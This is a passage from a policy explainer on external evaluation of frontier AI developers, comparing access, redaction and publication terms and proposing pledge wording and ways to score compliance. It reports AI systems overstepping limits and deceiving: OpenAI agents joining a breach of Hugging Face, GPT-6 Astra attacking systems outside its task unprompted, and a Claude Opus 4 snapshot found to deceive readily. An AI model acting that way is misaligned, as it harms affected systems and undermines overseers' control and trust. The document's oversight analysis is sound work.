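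OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, as UA.News reported. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals in October, an employee with a concern might well decide not to approach Apollo.

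Transluce has the most detailed public terms, because it published them itself. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good term for any agreement because it makes refusals public.

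METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such work. The second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the agreement for it was only preliminary when OpenAI announced it.

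Goodfire will use its software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly for the developer does little to inform anyone else.

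#### Does OpenAI have a veto?

The published terms don't give OpenAI a general veto over what Apollo or Transluce conclude, though critics of the agreements say it keeps too much control. Transluce has editorial control of its report. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

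But OpenAI can block some kinds of evidence. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will study at least one such model. If it found that this model deceives people, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. This gap is serious. A company may keep a model internal because it behaves badly, and OpenAI said that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

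Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose a Northlight engineer tells an evaluator about the 36 crashes. Under this rule, the evaluator could report the crashes if it found them in the logs. If it had no logs and Northlight wouldn't confirm the engineer's account, the evaluator could say only that Northlight had declined to confirm information and how that limited the evaluator's conclusions. How much harm the rule does depends mostly on how good the evaluator's other access is.

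Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. That is a fair description of OpenAI's control over what they can access and whom they interview, but it would exaggerate its control over their conclusions.

### The terms side by side

METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI is missing from the table because OpenAI described their terms in more general language.

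| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Models, code and records relevant to four claims, and staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
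| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise | Confidential information, with Apollo free to explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information, with Transluce free to report a meaningful effect |

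The redaction terms differ more than they seem to. A company allowed to redact "non-public information" could remove nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since the evaluator is there to see what the public can't. It could redact much less if the terms limited it to a short list of categories.

Critics tend to overlook one comparison in which OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's. SecureBio needs approval to publish its work on Anthropic, while Apollo and Transluce don't need OpenAI's approval to publish their conclusions about released models.

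### Altman's promise of 12 September

In September, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz argued that the November agreements don't meet this promise, though he welcomed them and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. To him this looked like a retreat from the stronger promise, and he hoped the pilots would lead to the promised access.

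The evaluators' statements support him. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. TecnoAndroid reported that Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights and believes a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

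OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The access OpenAI gave looks deep in places, since few outsiders have examined checkpoints from a developer's largest training run. But it covers only selected subjects, whereas an employee is free to follow a lead into a subject that nobody planned to study. The lack of standards doesn't explain this limit very well either, because Anthropic had no standards to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier.

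The November agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise, although later ones still could. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI's claim about the Accord is easier to accept, because the Accord requires only one outside partner and no particular level of access. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring probably comes closest to the Accord's wording on whether controls work as intended.

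### Are the companies' reasons for limits good?

The companies want to protect security, trade secrets and customers' privacy. All three are legitimate, but they justify different limits.

Security is a strong reason to control how an evaluator works, because each additional person with access to a model's files is someone a thief could bribe or hack. Companies can reduce that risk and still let evaluators see the evidence by requiring them to use company devices on company premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Security is also a good reason to keep a working attack out of a public report until the company has fixed the weakness.

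Trade secrets are a harder case because, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, information that companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Training methods are one example. A company has reason to worry about sharing them, because METR works with several of its competitors and an evaluator's staff may later join one of them. A confidentiality agreement and a waiting period before such a move would reduce the danger, but neither helps once a secret is published. The argument for redacting trade secrets from the published report is therefore much stronger than the argument for withholding them from the evaluator.

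Privacy is the best reason for withholding something from the evaluator itself. Northlight's customers didn't agree to let a research group read their conversations with Heron. But checking whether Northlight's monitoring catches misuse requires looking at some real use. Northlight could remove names from a random sample of conversations, or ask some customers for permission. If the sample is still too sensitive, the evaluator could write the instructions for a review and watch Northlight's staff carry it out.

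Legal privilege protects a company's ability to ask its lawyers for honest advice. But a company can easily abuse it by copying a lawyer into an ordinary discussion of test results and then calling the discussion privileged. The company should at least tell the evaluator how many relevant documents it has withheld on this ground and what they are about.

### Wording that would close the gap

> We will give our evaluator the same access to models, tools, documents and staff as our own risk assessors have. This includes versions without safeguards and models we use only internally. Before work starts, we will publish a short list of what we will withhold and why. When we withhold something relevant, we will tell the evaluator that it exists and answer questions about how it affects the risk. The evaluator may speak privately to any employee who agrees. It will have at least 20 business days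 with the version we intend to release. The evaluator may publish its conclusions without our approval, including conclusions about internal models. We will have ten business days to make redactions, and may redact only customer data, legally privileged information, trade secrets, and details that would help an attacker. The evaluator may say what kind of information we removed, whether it agrees with the removal, and how the removal affects its conclusions. It will publish a list of the access we refused. The independent committee of our board will receive the unredacted report on the same day as our managers. For each main conclusion, the evaluator will state what it examined, for how long, and which AI Assurance Level the evidence supports.

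## What the company must do with the findings

The Accord's only instruction to the independent directors who receive an evaluator's report is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", meaning corrected. Directors can overrule managers who want to rush a release, but the company still decides what counts as an issue, how soon to fix it, whom to tell and whether to delay the release.

Suppose Northlight's evaluator repeats the 36 break-in attempts that crashed, and Heron succeeds in 8 of them. Heron's score rises from 14 to 22, above the threshold of 20. Northlight's managers might reply that the crashes were a fault in the test, so there is no issue with Heron. Desai considered a similar case, in which a developer disputes a finding or pushes to narrow its scope. Under the Accord, nobody outside the company settles such a dispute. Even if Northlight accepts the new score, it could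 "remediate" the issue by raising its threshold to 25.

The Accord has no deadline for a fix either. Its opening lines, as quoted by The Western Journal, call for controls to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved", but the directors' duty further down omits the word "promptly". The directors also have no schedule beyond the meeting that the companies aim to hold by the end of January. If Northlight's committee meets every three months, a report that arrives the day after a meeting could wait almost three months for the next one.

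In the meantime, Northlight could release Heron without telling customers about the score. That would do little harm for some problems, such as late reviews of flags, which Northlight can speed up after the release. But if Heron is too good at breaking into computers, attackers can use it until the fix arrives. If Northlight let people download Heron, it could never correct their copies.

### What the safety frameworks do with an outside finding

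A company could fill these gaps in its safety framework. Northlight's framework already restricts Heron if it completes more than 20 break-ins. Northlight would only need to add that an outsider's count overrides its own, so that the outsider's count of 22 would trigger the restriction even though Northlight counted 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such rule. At all three companies, insiders decide whether to release a model, and an outsider's finding has no fixed effect on the decision.

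Anthropic has gone furthest in writing rules for outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a section on external review of the company's Risk Reports, the documents in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose. The section covers how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they work, what access they have, and what their review contains. It has no part devoted to what Anthropic must do if a reviewer disagrees.

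Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, so its approval makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer. If every Risk Report were externally reviewed, the Trust would have little need for the power to request a review.

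Reviews can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers Mythos 5, a model whose system card Anthropic had published in June. SecureBio's review of one chapter was still under way in mid-October, as Reuters reported. Its conclusions may improve how Anthropic handles the next model. (The report also contains Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. That might catch mistakes, but it isn't an outside opinion.)

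A bad finding need not stop Anthropic, even if its own staff made it. The current series of the policy, which began with version 3.0 in February 2026, "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy positions, wrote that description in a list that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces. An outsider's finding is unlikely to have more force than one by the company's staff.

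In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Whether Anthropic now owes the public an external review therefore depends on which part it activated, and statements from earlier in the year may be out of date.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs their findings along with other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so a later version may have changed this process.

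The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, an internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. Outside experts can contribute evidence to the safety case, but they don't vote on it.

### Four findings and what followed

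#### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people far too readily. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot internally or externally.

Apollo gave this advice before Claude 4's release. The public learned of it on release day, 22 May 2025, from Anthropic's system card.

Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It continued training the model and wrote in the system card that the behaviour came partly from a flaw it had since largely corrected. It concluded from its own tests of later versions that the remaining concerns were not a major new risk.

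The developer may well have fixed the problem, but the system card included no second assessment by Apollo, so readers had to take the developer's word for it. A short retest of the release version would have given them better evidence.

#### METR and Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It was more critical in its 2026 review of the argument about automated research. According to the blog thezvi's summary of a METR review in October, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

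The pilot review came five months after Anthropic released Opus 4. The material METR (2025) received included the evidence Anthropic had already used to decide that the model didn't need stricter safeguards for autonomous behaviour. METR could judge whether that decision was sound but couldn't influence it.

Anthropic responded mainly by supplying information and allowing METR to publish criticism.

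At the start of the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that its argument depended on. METR could not publish the answers, so the public doesn't know exactly what Anthropic confirmed. Anthropic had no published duty to revise an argument that its reviewer found inadequate.

#### METR, Redwood and the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, published findings on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

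The researchers were investigating an incident, so they had no release to approve or delay. But OpenAI began rolling out its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after the researchers published.

OpenAI had paused some of its training before the findings came out. According to OpenAI's post "Path to Astra", it restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, two days after the researchers published.

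With only two days, outsiders had little time to read the findings, let alone check whether the new safeguards addressed them. In July, METR had published the questions that a thorough external investigation of such an incident should answer. A developer could commit to a list like this before anything goes wrong, and promise not to resume the affected work until outside investigators have checked its fix.

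#### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect dangerous activity) switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked systems outside its assigned task without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests".

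UK AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have seen some of the results before the public did.

At launch, OpenAI said the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This helps when a user asks for an attack, but it less clearly addresses UK AISI's finding, which concerned a model that attacked without being asked.

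To judge OpenAI's decision, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI first saw the result and how often the behaviour occurs with the classifiers on. The 29.2% figure doesn't show either, but OpenAI could have explained both in a response published alongside the report.

### From acknowledgement to a delayed release

Apollo's advice was the only one of these findings that clearly addressed whether to deploy a version that was still unreleased, and even then Anthropic had no rule that told it how to respond. A pledge could contain one of five duties, from weakest to strongest:

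1. Acknowledge. The company confirms in writing that it has received the finding, so it can't later claim that nobody told it.
2. Publish a response. The company tells the public about the finding and what it intends to do. METR did this for itself when it disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of them the theft of a key to public models, and described how it had responded.
3. Comply or explain. The company follows the evaluator's recommendation or publishes specific reasons for not following it. Companies listed in Britain have long worked under a similar rule for their corporate governance code.
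4. Remediate by a date and retest. The company fixes the problem by a deadline, and the evaluator checks the fix.
5. Hold release. The company doesn't release the model until the evaluator has confirmed the fix or an accountable body has overruled the evaluator.

Suppose Northlight plans to release Heron to everyone on 20 May. On 10 May, its evaluator reports the corrected score of 22. Northlight's engineers can build a filter that blocks most break-in attempts by 24 May, and the evaluator needs another week to test it. For each duty, the table shows what would happen if Northlight did only what that duty required.

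| Duty | What Northlight does | Who can use Heron on 20 May | What the public knows on 20 May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge | It emails the evaluator to confirm receipt. | Everyone | Nothing, unless the evaluator publishes |
| Publish a response | It reports the new score and promises to "look into it". | Everyone | The score, but no plan |
| Comply or explain | It argues in public that 14 is still the right score. | Everyone | The score and Northlight's reasons |
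| Remediate by a date and retest | It promises a filter by 24 May and a retest by 31 May. | Everyone | The score and both dates |
| Hold release | It builds the filter and waits for the retest. | Vetted customers | The score and the reason for the delay |

Under "comply or explain", Northlight might write that the evaluator used newer test software for the 36 repeated attempts, so those attempts aren't comparable with the other 64. The evaluator could answer that the only difference is that the newer software doesn't crash. A customer who knows little about testing could follow this exchange, and would notice if Northlight had no reply. That could persuade Northlight to restrict Heron after all, because it might lose more sales from a bad explanation than from a short restriction.

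The two strongest duties differ in who bears the risk while Northlight finishes the fix. If the duty is to meet a deadline and have the fix retested, attackers have eleven days, from 20 to 31 May, to use a version whose fix no outsider has confirmed. If Northlight must hold the release instead, it loses eleven days of general sales, which at $3 million a day would be $33 million, less whatever it earns from vetted customers in the meantime.

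### Should an outsider's finding be able to stop a release?

The argument for making findings binding is that a company is badly placed to judge a new finding fairly just before a release. It has the most to lose from a delay then, because it has announced a date and its competitors may be about to release their own models. If it decides months earlier which findings will stop a release, it can do so before it knows which of its products the rule will affect.

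A binding rule also makes evaluation more useful to the company's own safety staff. Without one, an engineer at Northlight who thinks the company should delay Heron has to persuade managers who want to sell it. With a rule in place, she only has to show that the evaluator's finding meets the published condition.

One objection is that evaluators make mistakes, and chance alone can produce a false alarm. A model with a true success rate of 18% would succeed in more than 20 of 100 break-in attempts about a quarter of the time, so an evaluator could stop a release that Northlight's framework was meant to allow. If Northlight required two separate tests to exceed the threshold, false alarms for this model would fall to about 6%. But a model with a true rate of 22% would then pass about 60% of the time. The company and the evaluator can't avoid this trade-off, but they can agree before testing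 how many attempts to run and how to combine the results.

Thresholds are also unsettled. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If experts keep revising a threshold, a company can reasonably ask why crossing it should mean weeks of delay. But the company could promise to use whatever threshold was in force when testing began and apply any change only to the next model. It could then still revise its thresholds as it learns, but not for a model whose results it has already seen.

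The objection that evaluators would have power without responsibility is harder to answer. An evaluator that blocks Heron doesn't lose sales, and it doesn't answer to the hospital that wanted to use Heron to find holes in its network. People would blame the evaluator if it passed a dangerous model, but they would rarely notice if it delayed a safe one, so it has a reason to be too cautious. A pledge can reduce this problem by leaving the final decision to the independent directors. The evaluator's finding would start a short hold, and the directors would have to end or extend it and publish their reasons.

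Dario Amodei's proposal for legislation divides the work similarly. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to conduct mandatory tests. Regulators could block commercial releases, training or internal use if they judged the risks unacceptable. Unlike most evaluators, regulators answer to elected governments. Until such a law exists, independent directors are the nearest substitute for regulators.

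Competition is another reason companies resist. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who led the work on Anthropic's new policy defended the retreat from its older commitments. They objected to the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone while other developers made no similar commitments, and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI argued that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

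These are good arguments against promising an open-ended pause, but they are weaker against a hold of two or three weeks that ends when the company fixes a particular problem. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. He called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Mathur, he said no incident had prompted the delay. So at least one leading developer can wait, although choosing to delay doesn't prove that it would accept a delay imposed by an outsider.

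The more an evaluator's findings bind a company, the more the company gains by choosing a lenient evaluator or withholding evidence. A hold therefore needs the protections for independence and access described in the earlier sections.

On balance, a company should act on every serious finding or explain why it hasn't. It should hold the release if a finding puts the model over the company's own published threshold, since the company has already said that such a model needs more protection. It should also hold the release if a finding reveals a serious weakness that it couldn't correct afterward. For most other problems, a deadline and a retest are enough.

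### Checking the response with a compliance review

Somebody still has to check that the company did what it promised. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an independent outsider assess whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. The paper argued that such reviews could make a company more likely to comply and give people inside and outside it more reason to trust that it does.

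For Northlight, the reviewer would start by asking the evaluators, rather than Northlight's managers, for a list of every serious finding from the past year. It would then check when the managers and directors received each finding, what they decided, and whether they had published their reasons. Where Northlight claimed to have fixed a problem, the reviewer would look for the evaluator's retest and confirm that it covered the version customers were using. If the evaluators reported ten serious findings and Northlight's records contained only eight, the directors would learn more from the two missing findings than from another page about Northlight's commitment to safety.

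This review requires less expertise in frontier models than the original evaluation did, because the reviewer compares dates, versions and decisions with written rules. An ordinary audit firm could do much of it, which is useful while experienced model evaluators are scarce.

But a compliance reviewer can only hold a company to the company's own rules. If Northlight's framework doesn't mention outside findings, Northlight could ignore all ten findings and still pass. The framework therefore has to include a duty to address outside findings before the review takes place. GovAI thought Anthropic's Risk Reports were valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A compliance review could test some of the statements in those reports.

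Homewood and colleagues acknowledged that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, but thought practices from other industries could partly reduce these problems. They also considered how a review's findings could guide decisions about developing and deploying models, and set out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. A company new to such reviews could start by having its responses to outside findings reviewed, because there are fewer of them to check than rules in a whole framework.

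### Wording that would close the gap

The clause below lets the evaluator decide which findings are serious, so managers can't avoid a duty by calling a finding minor. Directors may disagree, but they must do so publicly.

> We will acknowledge every finding from our evaluator within two business days and send it to our board's independent committee at the same time. If the evaluator calls a finding serious, we will publish a response within ten business days and before we release the model. We will follow the evaluator's recommendation or give specific reasons for not doing so, and the evaluator may publish a reply. We will set a date for each fix, no more than 60 days away, and the evaluator will retest the version that customers use. We will not release a model more widely than our framework allows if the evaluator's result puts it over one of our thresholds, or if the evaluator finds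 a serious weakness that we couldn't correct after release. We will use the thresholds that were in force when testing began. Only the independent committee may end a hold before a successful retest, and it will publish its reasons first. If a serious finding concerns a model already in use, the committee will decide within five business days whether to restrict access until we fix the problem. We may leave out details that would help an attacker, but we will publish the existence of the finding and our decision. Once a year, an outside reviewer will use the evaluators' list of findings to check whether our responses kept this promise, and will publish the result.

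## How to measure whether companies have kept their pledges

A reviewer who has the evaluators' list of findings can check a company's conduct fairly well. Customers, journalists and officials rarely have that list, so they have to work from the pledge, the system card and whatever else the company and its evaluators have published.

### Turning a promise into a score

Suppose Northlight promised that "an independent laboratory will test Heron before release, and we will publish its findings". Northlight may have done only part of this, so a checker can't simply mark the promise as kept or broken. The checker should first split it into indicators, which are small factual questions that evidence can settle, and write them down before looking at the evidence, to avoid choosing questions that give the answer they expected.

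Next, the checker collects the evidence and notes who produced each item. A laboratory's confirmation that it tested Heron is stronger evidence than Northlight's claim that the laboratory did. The checker then marks each indicator as kept, broken, undisclosed (no public evidence either way) or not due.

| Indicator | Public evidence | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did an outside laboratory test Heron? | The system card names the laboratory, which confirms it. | Kept |
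| Was the laboratory independent? | Neither side has revealed who paid or what other business they do together. | Undisclosed |
| Did it finish before the release? | It finished on 12 May, and Northlight released Heron on 20 May. | Kept |
| Did it test the version that Northlight released? | The laboratory's report names an earlier version. | Broken |
| Did Northlight publish the findings? | Northlight published one paragraph of its own about them. | Broken |

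Northlight kept two of the five parts, so its score is 60% if the laboratory is independent and 40% if it isn't. Publishing that range is fairer than publishing only 40%, which would count missing information as a broken promise. Another checker might count the single paragraph as publication, so two people should score the evidence separately and report any disagreements.

A company's silence should count against it more when disclosure would do less harm. Northlight would do almost no harm by naming its laboratory's other clients, so its silence is a reason for some suspicion. Withholding the details of a successful break-in would tell us very little, because publishing them would help attackers.

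### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check of this kind covers the commitments that the Biden White House brokered in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 indicators. A company got 1 point for each indicator that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met, and 0 otherwise.

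Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

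Eight of the 16 companies got the point for external red-teaming. They included five of the Accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI). The sixth, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft didn't get the point. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list.

The point for external red-teaming was fairly easy to earn. Anthropic got it for working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a red-teaming challenge. This evidence doesn't show that an outsider tested every major release within the commitment's scope, as the commitment requires.

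Companies did worse on third-party reporting, which covers bug bounties and other rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. The average score was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found the low scores especially surprising because companies have an incentive to publicise a bounty. The absence of public information about a bounty is therefore stronger evidence of failure than similar silence on most of the other commitments.

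A company could get a 0 by doing nothing or by publishing nothing. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got 0 for internal red-teaming because it wasn't clear which risks the tests covered. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

Some of the points are also misleading, because eight companies that don't make audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, a total of 32 points. Removing those points and the 32 combinations they came from lowers the average from 53.3% to 50%. A checker should use a fifth mark, "not applicable", for such cases.

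### What public evidence cannot show

Public evidence can't establish that a company's statements are true. A company may report in a system card that an outside laboratory tested a model for three weeks, but readers can't verify this unless the laboratory confirms it.

Some evaluators also keep results secret for good reasons. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the British institute now called UK AISI said that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and that it never endorses any particular model as safe. So if a company announces that UK AISI tested its model and no results follow, readers shouldn't assume that the model passed.

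It is also hard to tell whether a pledge changed anything. A company that already hired outside red teams in 2022 could score well on the 2023 commitments without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether their behaviour had changed. For the Accord, that report would be due on 29 March 2027.

### The AI Safety Index

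The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers, including all the Accord's signatories except Nvidia. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas each expert knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit.

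In risk assessment, which includes outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. xAI was the only one of the five that didn't answer the survey, so its low grade reflects some mixture of doing less and disclosing less, and the Index can't separate the two. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

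One indicator in the Index records whether independent experts checked a company's own safety evaluations and its interpretation of the results. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. The Index covers one recent model from each company, so it can miss earlier outside reviews, such as METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report.

The grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that kept very modest promises could still get an F. The overall grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Somebody checking a pledge about outside testing should ignore the overall grade and read the evidence the graders received.

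### What the signatories disclosed about outside testing

The table below draws on system cards and the companies' survey answers. It shows the position in June 2026, and several of the models listed already have successors. A checker can fill in the same columns for a newer model from its system card.

| Company and model | Evaluators named | Longest test period | Deepest access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
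| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Undisclosed | Pre-release versions, with the model's full reasoning for alignment tests | Evaluator may publish after Anthropic's review and possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Two to three weeks | Pre-release versions, including one that doesn't refuse harmful requests | Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results |
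| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Model with its safety filters off | Google published its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Undisclosed | Version that doesn't refuse harmful requests | Undisclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

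There is no column for how the company responded, because the Index's evidence on outside testing doesn't include it. Checking the response would require comparing the evaluators' own reports with the system card, and often only one of the two exists.

The test periods were short. Three weeks is 15 business days, fewer than the EU Code's 20. These are also the longest periods any outside evaluator got, so other evaluators may have had less time.

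A long list of named organisations can make a company's external evaluation look more independent than it was. Meta named eight, more than any other company, but four of them worked on biological risks, and their work included modelling threats and designing experiments. This work is useful, but a firm that helped design a company's tests isn't an independent check on them.

OpenAI told the institute that it has no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR. Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular weren't on that list. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it says payment never depends on the results.

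The companies also differed in when outside testing took place. Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely, while Meta reported that outside tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use. The Index's summary lists OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but the detailed evidence also includes Meta's answer. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have kept a promise of outside tests "before public release", but whether it kept a promise of tests "before deployment" would depend on whether internal use counts as deployment.

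### Access to models after the Bletchley summit

Vague wording like this has already caused two public disputes. The first began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that governments and leading AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Nobody seems to have published a detailed text of the agreement.

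In 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hadn't given the UK institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter noted in its summary of the report that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, before the institute had time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

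The UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* was more positive. It described "real engagement" from the leading companies and noted that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment. AISI's account is compatible with Politico's, since it would be true even if only one company had cooperated.

Others treated the missing access as a broken promise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described the voluntary agreements as fraying because three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the UK's AI Safety Institute asked for. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs thought refusing access went against the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Ian Hogarth, the AI Safety Institute's chair, wrote that companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. He was responding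 to a Financial Times report, relayed by China Daily, in which people close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the tests.

A checker could turn Sunak's sentence into two different indicators. One is whether each company gave the UK institute every major new model before release, which three companies failed to do if Politico was right. The other is whether each company worked with a government on testing new models, and a single joint exercise might satisfy it, perhaps even one with the US institute. Sunak's words fit both, so neither the companies nor their critics could prove whether the pledge had been kept. Naming the institute, the models and the number of days would have settled most of the argument.

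In September 2026, TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic hadn't given UK AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before launch, though it had given access to comparable American organisations. TNW hadn't verified this. The Financial Times called it the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports about Claude 3, or with what happened to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

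### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

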